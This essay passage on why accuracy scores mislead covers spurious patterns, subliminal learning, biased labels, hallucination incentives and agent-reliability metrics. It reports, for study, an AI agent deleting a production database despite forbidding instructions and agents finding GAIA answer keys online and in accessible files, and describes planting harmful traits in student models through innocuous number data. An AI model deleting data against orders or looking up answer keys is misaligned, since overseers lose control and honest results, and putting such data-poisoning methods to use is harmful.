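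With the strongest noise pattern, altering between one and three training pictures was enough to raise this count significantly in all three collections and for both classes the team tried. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed. For handwritten digits, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% no matter how many training pictures the team altered. When they added the pattern to test pictures from other classes, accuracy began to fall more steeply once they had altered somewhere between 10 and 100 training pictures.

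The tens of thousands of unaltered pictures give little protection because none of them shows the pattern with a different label. In the two-hospital example, cases from B made the mark a weaker predictor of illness because they included healthy patients with the mark and ill patients without it. A rare pattern may have no such counterexamples, and adding pictures without the pattern does not provide any.

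The researchers also tried natural patterns, using photographs of objects in different settings. They removed every training photograph with a particular setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs made the model significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that kind of object. The other four trials showed no significant effect, so models don't learn every coincidence. Two standard techniques, adding random noise to the inputs and penalising large weights, reduced the problem without much loss of accuracy, but neither removed it.

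### Traits that nobody can see in the data

A developer who inspects the training data might find a mark in the corner or ten autumn photographs of aeroplanes, but inspection can't reveal everything a model learns from data. Companies now often train one language model (the student) on text produced by another (the teacher). Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from text that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, *Nature*, April 2026).

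Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every reply that was not purely numbers in the right format and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these replies, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

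Several controls help rule out simpler explanations. Copies trained on numbers from a teacher with no instruction showed no comparable change, so training on numbers alone did not cause it. Copies trained on numbers from teachers instructed to love other animals did not name owls more often either. When the researchers put the same number lists in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, its answers stayed the same, which suggests that the lists contained no reference to owls that a model could recognise by reading.

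The researchers also tested a more harmful trait. They trained GPT-4.1 on computer code with security flaws, which earlier research had found makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This teacher then produced lists of numbers, and the filter also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the lists gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those with the correct answer and no sign of harmful intent. About 8% of the students' answers were still harmful, and some recommended murder. Checking that every training example is correct therefore does not ensure that the student behaves well.

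The effect was reliable only when teacher and student came from the same base model, the model that developers start from when they add further training or instructions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, but they reportedly share the same starting weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this condition. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the student's training questions. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd, and

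(JᵀJd) · d = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the questions are about, and except in special cases it moves partly in the same direction. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would fail. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after full training.

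Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the standard instructions placed before each question. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 13% without them, compared with 9% for the untrained model. An auditor who tested with different instructions could miss the trait.

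Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that with enough data, the effect occurs without LoRA. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while one with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both methods passed on the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists forty times did not have the same effect in students with large add-ons. They suggest that a student can memorise a few thousand individual lists, but that with many more it becomes simpler to adopt whatever made the teacher produce them. In this case, more data of the same kind makes the unwanted result more likely.

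Teacher and student may not always need the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences could also pass between small models with different starting weights and training data, but usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase in the probability of the target animal was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, those figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can be transmitted too. Students trained on a better teacher's answers to ordinary instructions improved at counting letters, by 32.5 percentage points in one set-up. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, which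 scored 9.3%.

Most of this research concerns simple preferences, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are unlike those in the most advanced applications. They recommend that safety evaluations record where data and models come from. An auditor who knew that a harmful model had written the mathematics solutions would have reason to worry, even if reading the solutions revealed nothing wrong. Somebody might also be able to use such data to plant a behaviour deliberately.

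### Wrong labels and missing information

More data also can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Need for care is hard to measure, so the developers had trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's treatment. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

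If the program had treated equally ill patients equally, the share of Black patients among those it automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Records from millions more patients would have made the cost predictions more precise but would not have corrected this disparity, because they would have contained the same difference in spending. Testing the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem either. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label, training a version to predict a combination of cost and health, the excess of illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

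Even with the right labels, the inputs may not contain enough information to determine the outcome. At hospital B, the shadow on the lung is misleading for 15% of patients, and the mark carries no information. A model that has only these two features can't be right for more than 85% of B's patients, however many X-rays its developers collect. A blood test might raise this limit by giving the model new information about each patient.

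A large social science project, the Fragile Families Challenge, met this kind of limit or something close to it. In the challenge, 160 research teams used data on 4,242 American families, including thousands of facts about many of them from the child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four inputs chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries.

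This result doesn't prove that the outcomes are unpredictable, because a few thousand families is a small sample for so many inputs, and data on more families might have helped the complex models. But a teenager's grades can also depend on events after age nine, such as an illness or a good teacher. The teams had no way of knowing about those events, and data on more families wouldn't have changed that.

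### The case for scale and variety

There is also good evidence for expecting more data to solve these problems. In most of Compton and colleagues' comparisons, adding data from the second hospital helped. The BiT image models, trained on a much larger collection, performed far better on distorted photographs than ResNet-50 did, though BiT was also a larger model. General-purpose language models also performed better than pathology models on tissue images from different hospitals. A more varied collection is more likely to include cases that contradict an accidental pattern.

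More training data helps only if the link between the pattern and the diagnosis varies. Suppose the developer collects X-rays from a hundred hospitals, and the mark is more common on ill patients' X-rays at some and on healthy patients' X-rays at others. If the mark matches the diagnosis half the time on average, a model that can't recognise the hospital gains nothing by using it. But if doctors at all hundred hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, the look of a portable X-ray will predict illness throughout the data. The model could still judge a seriously ill patient to be healthier than they are if they walked to the main X-ray department.

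A developer who knows about the mark can remove its influence without finding any new patients. For each X-ray, they add a copy with the same label, erasing the mark if the original has it and inserting it if not. The mark then matches the diagnosis in exactly half the images. Developers can't do this for a pattern they haven't noticed, so it matters whether training a model not to rely on known misleading patterns also makes it rely less on unknown ones.

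In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with models that answer questions about photographs. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and looked for errors caused by a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that makes a model answer "rainy" although the sun is shining. For each suspected feature, they generated ten images with it and ten without it. They kept a case only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the feature. This left 124 types of misleading feature.

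They then trained two models on the generated images for some of these types and tested them on photographs of other types. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Random guessing would be right on about 41% of the misleading photographs.

| Further training | Misleading photographs, new types | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary photographs only | 34.4% | 79.8% |
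| Misleading images only | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Both | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on more ordinary photographs did not help with misleading ones, but training on varied misleading images more than doubled the model's accuracy on types absent from its training data. The second model, Llama-3.2-11B from Meta, improved from 41.6% to 80.0%. Each test covered only about 25 types, and the models were released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more accurate before this training. The gain is still far too large to be explained by which types happened to be in the test. Instructing Qwen to watch out for misleading features helped much less, raising its accuracy on the full set of misleading photographs from 37.9% to 51.6%.

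Training only on misleading images also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, by 14 percentage points for Qwen and nearly 17 for Llama. Yang and colleagues think models depend on shortcuts for some of that accuracy. An umbrella usually does mean rain, so a model that ignores it loses a useful clue when the sky is hard to see.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common misleading cases are in use. If they make up a share s of all cases, training on misleading images alone raises Qwen's overall accuracy only if

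43.2s > 14.0(1 − s)

which means that s must be above about 24%. With the mixed training set, the gain on misleading cases is smaller, but so is the loss on ordinary ones, and the break-even share falls to about 19%. If misleading cases are rarer than that, the untreated model will have the higher average accuracy. A developer might still prefer the treated one if errors on the misleading cases do more harm.

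## What does an average score leave out?

An auditor who sees only a model's average accuracy can't tell how much harm each error would do, or whether the errors fall mostly on one group of patients. The most harmful errors are often rare, and it takes a great many tests to show that an error is rare.

### How many clean tests are enough?

If a model fails on a share p of cases, it passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen n tests without a failure can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the one for which

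(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Three hundred tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. To show that a model fails less than once in a million cases, an auditor needs about three million tests without a failure. A clinic with 200 patients a day would take 41 years to supply them. If the model fails once, the auditor needs about 4.7 million tests in total.

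Some industries aim for much lower rates. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that American aviation regulators use a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming this would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft, so test flights alone can't do it. Rabanser and colleagues say that certification in such industries also requires systems to behave consistently and to degrade predictably under stress.

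The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, so results on three million X-rays from hospital A are weak evidence of how the model will perform at hospital B. The labels must also be correct. If one in a thousand is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 3,000 times in three million tests, and somebody has to recheck each of those cases.

The model also has to stay the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which may no longer apply when developers change the model, a prompt or a tool. Because of underspecification, retraining alone can mean that the auditor has to start counting again. An auditor can run fewer tests only if they know something else about the system, such as that a separate device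 stops a pump from delivering a dangerous dose.

### The patients an average hides

A model can also fail on most members of a small group without lowering its average score much. Researchers call this hidden stratification when the group is part of a labelled class but has no label of its own. It could happen with the X-rays of collapsed lungs that Zech and colleagues described, because one label covers both untreated patients and those who already have a chest tube. Suppose a model has learned mainly to detect the tube, and an auditor tests it on 10,000 X-rays.

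| Patients | X-rays | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 9,500 | 9,310 | 98% |
| Collapsed lung, tube in place | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,730 | 97.3% |

Sensitivity can be misleading too. The model finds 420 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 84%, but it would find only about 40% in an emergency department, where hardly anybody has a tube yet. A developer who chose models by average accuracy might prefer this model to a much safer one. A model that found 90 of the untreated patients but cleared 97% of the people without a collapsed lung, instead of 98%, would be right on 45 fewer X-rays overall.

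A model with 97.3% accuracy is wrong on 2.7% of cases, so it could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 2.7% or less of the test set. Even if it missed all 100 untreated patients, its accuracy would be 96.9%.

An auditor who thinks of the tube can have someone record which X-rays show one, and then calculate the accuracy for each group. An auditor who hasn't thought of it may still notice it by looking at the errors, because untreated patients account for 60 of the 80 missed collapsed lungs but only a fifth of the patients with the condition. Either method works only if the test set contains enough untreated patients. By the rule of three, the auditor needs about 300 of them without a single miss to show that a model misses less than 1%. A random sample would need about 30,000 X-rays to include that many, so it is easier to look for untreated patients directly.

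Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. If an auditor compares forty groups with the average at the usual 95% level, about two will look different by chance even if the model does equally well on all of them. The auditor should therefore test any group that looks different again on new cases.

### Accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy counts only correct answers, so a model gets no more credit for answering "I don't know" than for answering wrongly. Suppose model A knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40, with a one-in-four chance of getting each right. Model B knows 65 and declines the rest. On average, A will score 70% and B 65%, even though B knows more of the answers.

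| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| Model B | 65 | 0 | 35 | 65% | 65 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, even though model B has more knowledge and gives no wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each error would put model B ahead, as would any penalty of more than a sixth of a point.

If an error costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, while declining earns nothing. Guessing therefore pays only if

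p > L / (1 + L)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns zero. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. That threshold rises to 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive helps explain why language models produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. They asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

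Developers first train a language model to imitate an enormous amount of text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would learn to write dates where dates belong, but it couldn't work out a birthday it hadn't seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because when many facts appear only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed many others.

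Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. But developers compare their models on popular tests, and nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that the tests encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

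*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined the rest. Accuracy therefore favours o4-mini, which made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers added a note to each question that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and was right on 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. So its lower score on the ordinary test did not mean it could answer fewer questions correctly.

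They also tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table gives the results on the ordinary test. In the last two columns, a model loses a point for each wrong answer, so one that is always right scores 1 and one that always declines scores 0.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and check |
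|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. But it also lowered accuracy for all four models, because they sometimes declined questions they would have answered correctly. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would therefore leave the check out.

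Kalai and colleagues propose that testers write the scoring rule into each question, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer loses no points and decline when it loses many. In their experiment, the check then improved every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

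These results show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but they don't show how much of today's hallucination comes from developers responding to that reward. Stating the scoring rule also makes a test less like ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely tell a model how serious an error would be.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

A model that answers every question could still be useful if it warned people about its doubtful answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models seldom do this unprompted. 75.3% of their wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so hedging carried some information, but people who relied on every unhedged answer would still often have been misled. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so models had to assume something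 to answer them. Of the 471 answers that did so, only 27 stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context.

Users can ask for a number instead. The usual check on such numbers is calibration. An auditor sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence and calculates

calibration error = sum over groups of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where n is the number of answers in a group. The error is zero if, for example, the model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence.

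A model can be well calibrated without its confidence showing which answers are wrong. In an example adapted from Rabanser and colleagues, two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives 70% confidence every time, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The second gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 30% to its wrong ones. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 30, or 12.5 percentage points, yet someone who checked only the low-confidence answers would catch every mistake. In a more extreme case from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong is perfectly calibrated because it always reports 0% confidence.

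The first model lacks discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUC measures this, and it is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second. The hedging in *Wrong with Confidence* had an AUC of 0.56. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.21 and the second about 0.03.

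### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An average leaves out even more when a model acts instead of just answering. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. That counts as one failed task in a success rate, the same as a misspelt file name.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents can issue refunds and change bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Every agent tried every task five times, and the team calculated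 twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics compare or measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: success or failure, kinds of action, order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the request has a different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
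| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

For the robustness metrics, they made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the names and formats the tools used, and had GPT-4o reword each task five ways. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished. Another language model checked records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

The metric for success and failure is called outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of one task, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

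1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of its runs on a task that succeed. Two agents that each try five tasks five times and succeed on 80% of their runs can differ in consistency. If the first always solves the same four tasks and always fails the fifth, p is 1 for four tasks and 0 for the other, so (2p − 1)² is 1 for every task and its consistency is 1. If the second solves each task four times in five, p is 0.8 for every task and its consistency is 0.6², or 0.36.

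The first agent's owner can give the fifth task to a person and leave the rest to the agent, but the second agent's owner doesn't know which run will fail. If runs are independent, the second agent will complete a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time.

An agent that fails every time also gets a consistency of 1, so people have to look at this metric together with accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website run by the same team, the least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of its runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another agent succeeded on 71.1% and had a consistency of 0.71.

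### What improved in two years

Rabanser and colleagues averaged the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They reported safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a high average. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

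Calibration and safety improved noticeably in recent models. The newest models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the most recent models. In Princeton's results, the most accurate agent had 80.0% accuracy but a discrimination of only 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for telling its successes from its failures.

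Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but perform them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats but less well with new wordings of the same request. When the wording changed, they kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy, depending on the agent.

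Accuracy and reliability are still related. Across the 15 agents in the Princeton table, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so an auditor who knew only an agent's accuracy could make a good guess at its overall reliability. The correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency alone is only about 0.43. The comparison of growth rates also calls for some caution, because even the least accurate agent had an overall reliability of 0.69, which left much less room for improvement in reliability than in accuracy.

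In late November 2026, the website still listed the same 15 agents and had no results for GPT-6 models, which might perform differently. The most recent models listed were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The Princeton University team also describes problems it fixed before publishing its final results. Some agents had been finding copies of the GAIA answers online, and the answers were also in a file the agents could access. An earlier version of the consistency formula had given a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. The cleaner set of τ-bench tasks also made most agents look better calibrated, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident when the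 answer key is wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two sets of tasks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do. They ran each set with only one set of supporting software, so the same models might behave differently in other products. Where possible, they turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's output, so agents that need some randomness to do their best may be less consistent than these figures suggest. The safety results depend on another language model's judgement and on few cases. An agent that broke no rule in five attempts at each of 26 tasks would have 130 clean runs. Even if those runs were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 2.3% on the agent's violation rate.

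### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so separate measures of reliability are unnecessary. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence. They agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but say that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as models improve. In the meantime, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as the two with 80% success do.

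Under the consistency formula, an agent with average success rate a has the lowest outcome consistency, (2a − 1)², when its success rate is the same on every task. An agent with 80% success can therefore have any consistency between 0.36 and 1. With 98% success, the minimum is 0.92, so measuring consistency separately adds little.

High accuracy doesn't limit harm in the same way. An agent that succeeds on 98% of tasks still fails on one in fifty, and the success rate doesn't show whether it misnames a folder or deletes one. The agent may also succeed less often when the same tasks are worded differently. The objection is therefore strongest for consistency on familiar tasks and weak for safety and robustness.

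Rabanser and colleagues also suggest leaving out any reliability metric that conflicts with an agent's purpose. A tool for generating ideas, for example, would be less useful if it produced the same list every time. They would demand more reliability from agents that act alone. An assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still save time if a programmer reviews each suggestion before using it. If an agent issued refunds with nobody checking, the same failures would result in wrong payments.

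People can also make a system more reliable by letting it pass a case to a person when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete. Pan and colleagues count this as a success, though it would count as a failure under ordinary accuracy. An auditor who accepts this has to check how often the system does it, since a system could avoid all errors by passing on every case and doing no work.

### What European law requires besides accuracy

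The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires more than accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants and banks use to assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including ones that arise when they interact with people or other systems.

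Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. If the provider has measured a group separately, this could reveal poor performance that the average hides. Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

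Other articles of the Act cover the period after the test. The system must keep automatic logs, and people must be able to oversee it, override its output and stop it. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's lifetime and collect data on its performance in use. The Act sets no minimum figure for accuracy or robustness. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

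## Can a good record justify trust in a model nobody understands?

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a long record from the right conditions would be a good reason to trust a model even if it is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its path from input to output. Many of the failures described so far don't disprove this, because they involved records that were too short, came from the wrong place or used the wrong measure.

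### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies patients' moods. Explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, a drastic operation for breast cancer, because in theory removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. London's argument can be set out like this:

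1. Where people know little about causes, careful tests of whether something works are better evidence than a theory of why it should.
2. Doctors know little about causes in much of medicine, so they rightly use treatments that have passed such tests.
3. People can test an opaque model in the same way.
4. Using a less accurate model harms patients through missed diagnoses or needless procedures, and only some other benefit to patients could justify that harm.
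5. Therefore, doctors should not have a general rule of preferring models they understand to more accurate ones.

Suppose 500 patients have a disease. An opaque model finds 450 of them, and a model that doctors understand finds 420, with the same number of false alarms. Anyone who prefers the second model has to explain what patients gain in return for 30 more missed diagnoses. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models without such an explanation a "lethal prejudice".

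The third premise requires much more than a high test score. A trial of a painkiller measures whether patients feel better, while a test set only measures whether a model's outputs match the labels. London therefore wants developers to test models on several sets of data and compare them with current care in trials that measure patients' health. Doctors should then use a model only for the tasks it has been shown to do well in these tests, and hospitals should keep checking it.

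Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful reply to people who would refuse all opaque models. But they deny that a more accurate model always does patients more good, because the benefit depends on how doctors respond to it. If doctors acted on 80% of the opaque model's 450 correct warnings and 95% of the interpretable model's 420, they would treat 360 patients using the first and 399 using the second. London's fourth premise allows for this kind of benefit. The dispute is therefore partly about whether doctors behave this way, which a trial could settle for any two models. Hatherley and colleagues also question whether a model people can understand always has to be less accurate.

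### Reliability without insight

The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed a more general theory, called reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people can be justified in believing they have seen a friend without knowing how the brain recognises faces. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this theory to computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. In this version, called computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

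Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations.
- **Robustness analysis:** a comparison of differently built models to see whether they give the same result.
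- **Past use:** a history of successes and failures with the methods in the program.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists' judgement of the assumptions and of which results are plausible.

As an example of robustness, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other whole populations connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second predicted an epidemic 5–10% larger.

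*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and how well a model copes with data from new sources. The second is how well the model incorporates scientific knowledge, and the third is scrutiny by other researchers. For example, after an AI system called BenevolentAI picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The team behind the proposal largely accepted this limit on its use.

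Durán's example of high accuracy without justification is a 2016 model that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. It had an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean it classified about 95% of the photographs correctly, but AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, not the share it classifies correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the model with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing anyone was a criminal on the basis of their face. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the model had no connection with what researchers know about either.

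The argument for trusting some opaque models then runs:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right over the relevant range of cases, and if there are good reasons to think so.
2. Tests, comparisons with other models, past use, expert knowledge and outside scrutiny can provide those reasons without anyone following the model's steps.
3. Some opaque models have enough support of this kind.
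4. Therefore, people can be justified in believing what those models output.

This supports trusting a model without understanding it, but not trusting it on accuracy alone. Durán considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient, and takes reliability to be a model's tendency to be right, not just its past success. It is hard to decide how much support is enough. Neither work gives a way to weigh the indicators against each other, and Durán says their weight depends on the context, so two auditors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to trust it.

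### Running the model at will

Shen makes a bolder claim, that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, while understanding its workings is neither. The argument for sufficiency is short:

1. To trust a model is to expect its behaviour to meet a stated contract.
2. Someone who can run the model on any data, and score it on any task, can find out how it behaves.
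3. They can do this without seeing inside the model.
4. Therefore, the ability to run the model is sufficient for judging it, and understanding its workings is not necessary.

Shen then argues that understanding alone is not enough for complex models. Programmers read each other's code but also test it, because reading misses errors. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned people about possible bugs in a program because he had only proved it correct, not tried it. Shen's title says without qualification that running a model is necessary, but the text says this only of "many real problems". People can judge a simple enough model, such as a rule that refers everyone over 70 to a specialist, just by reading it.

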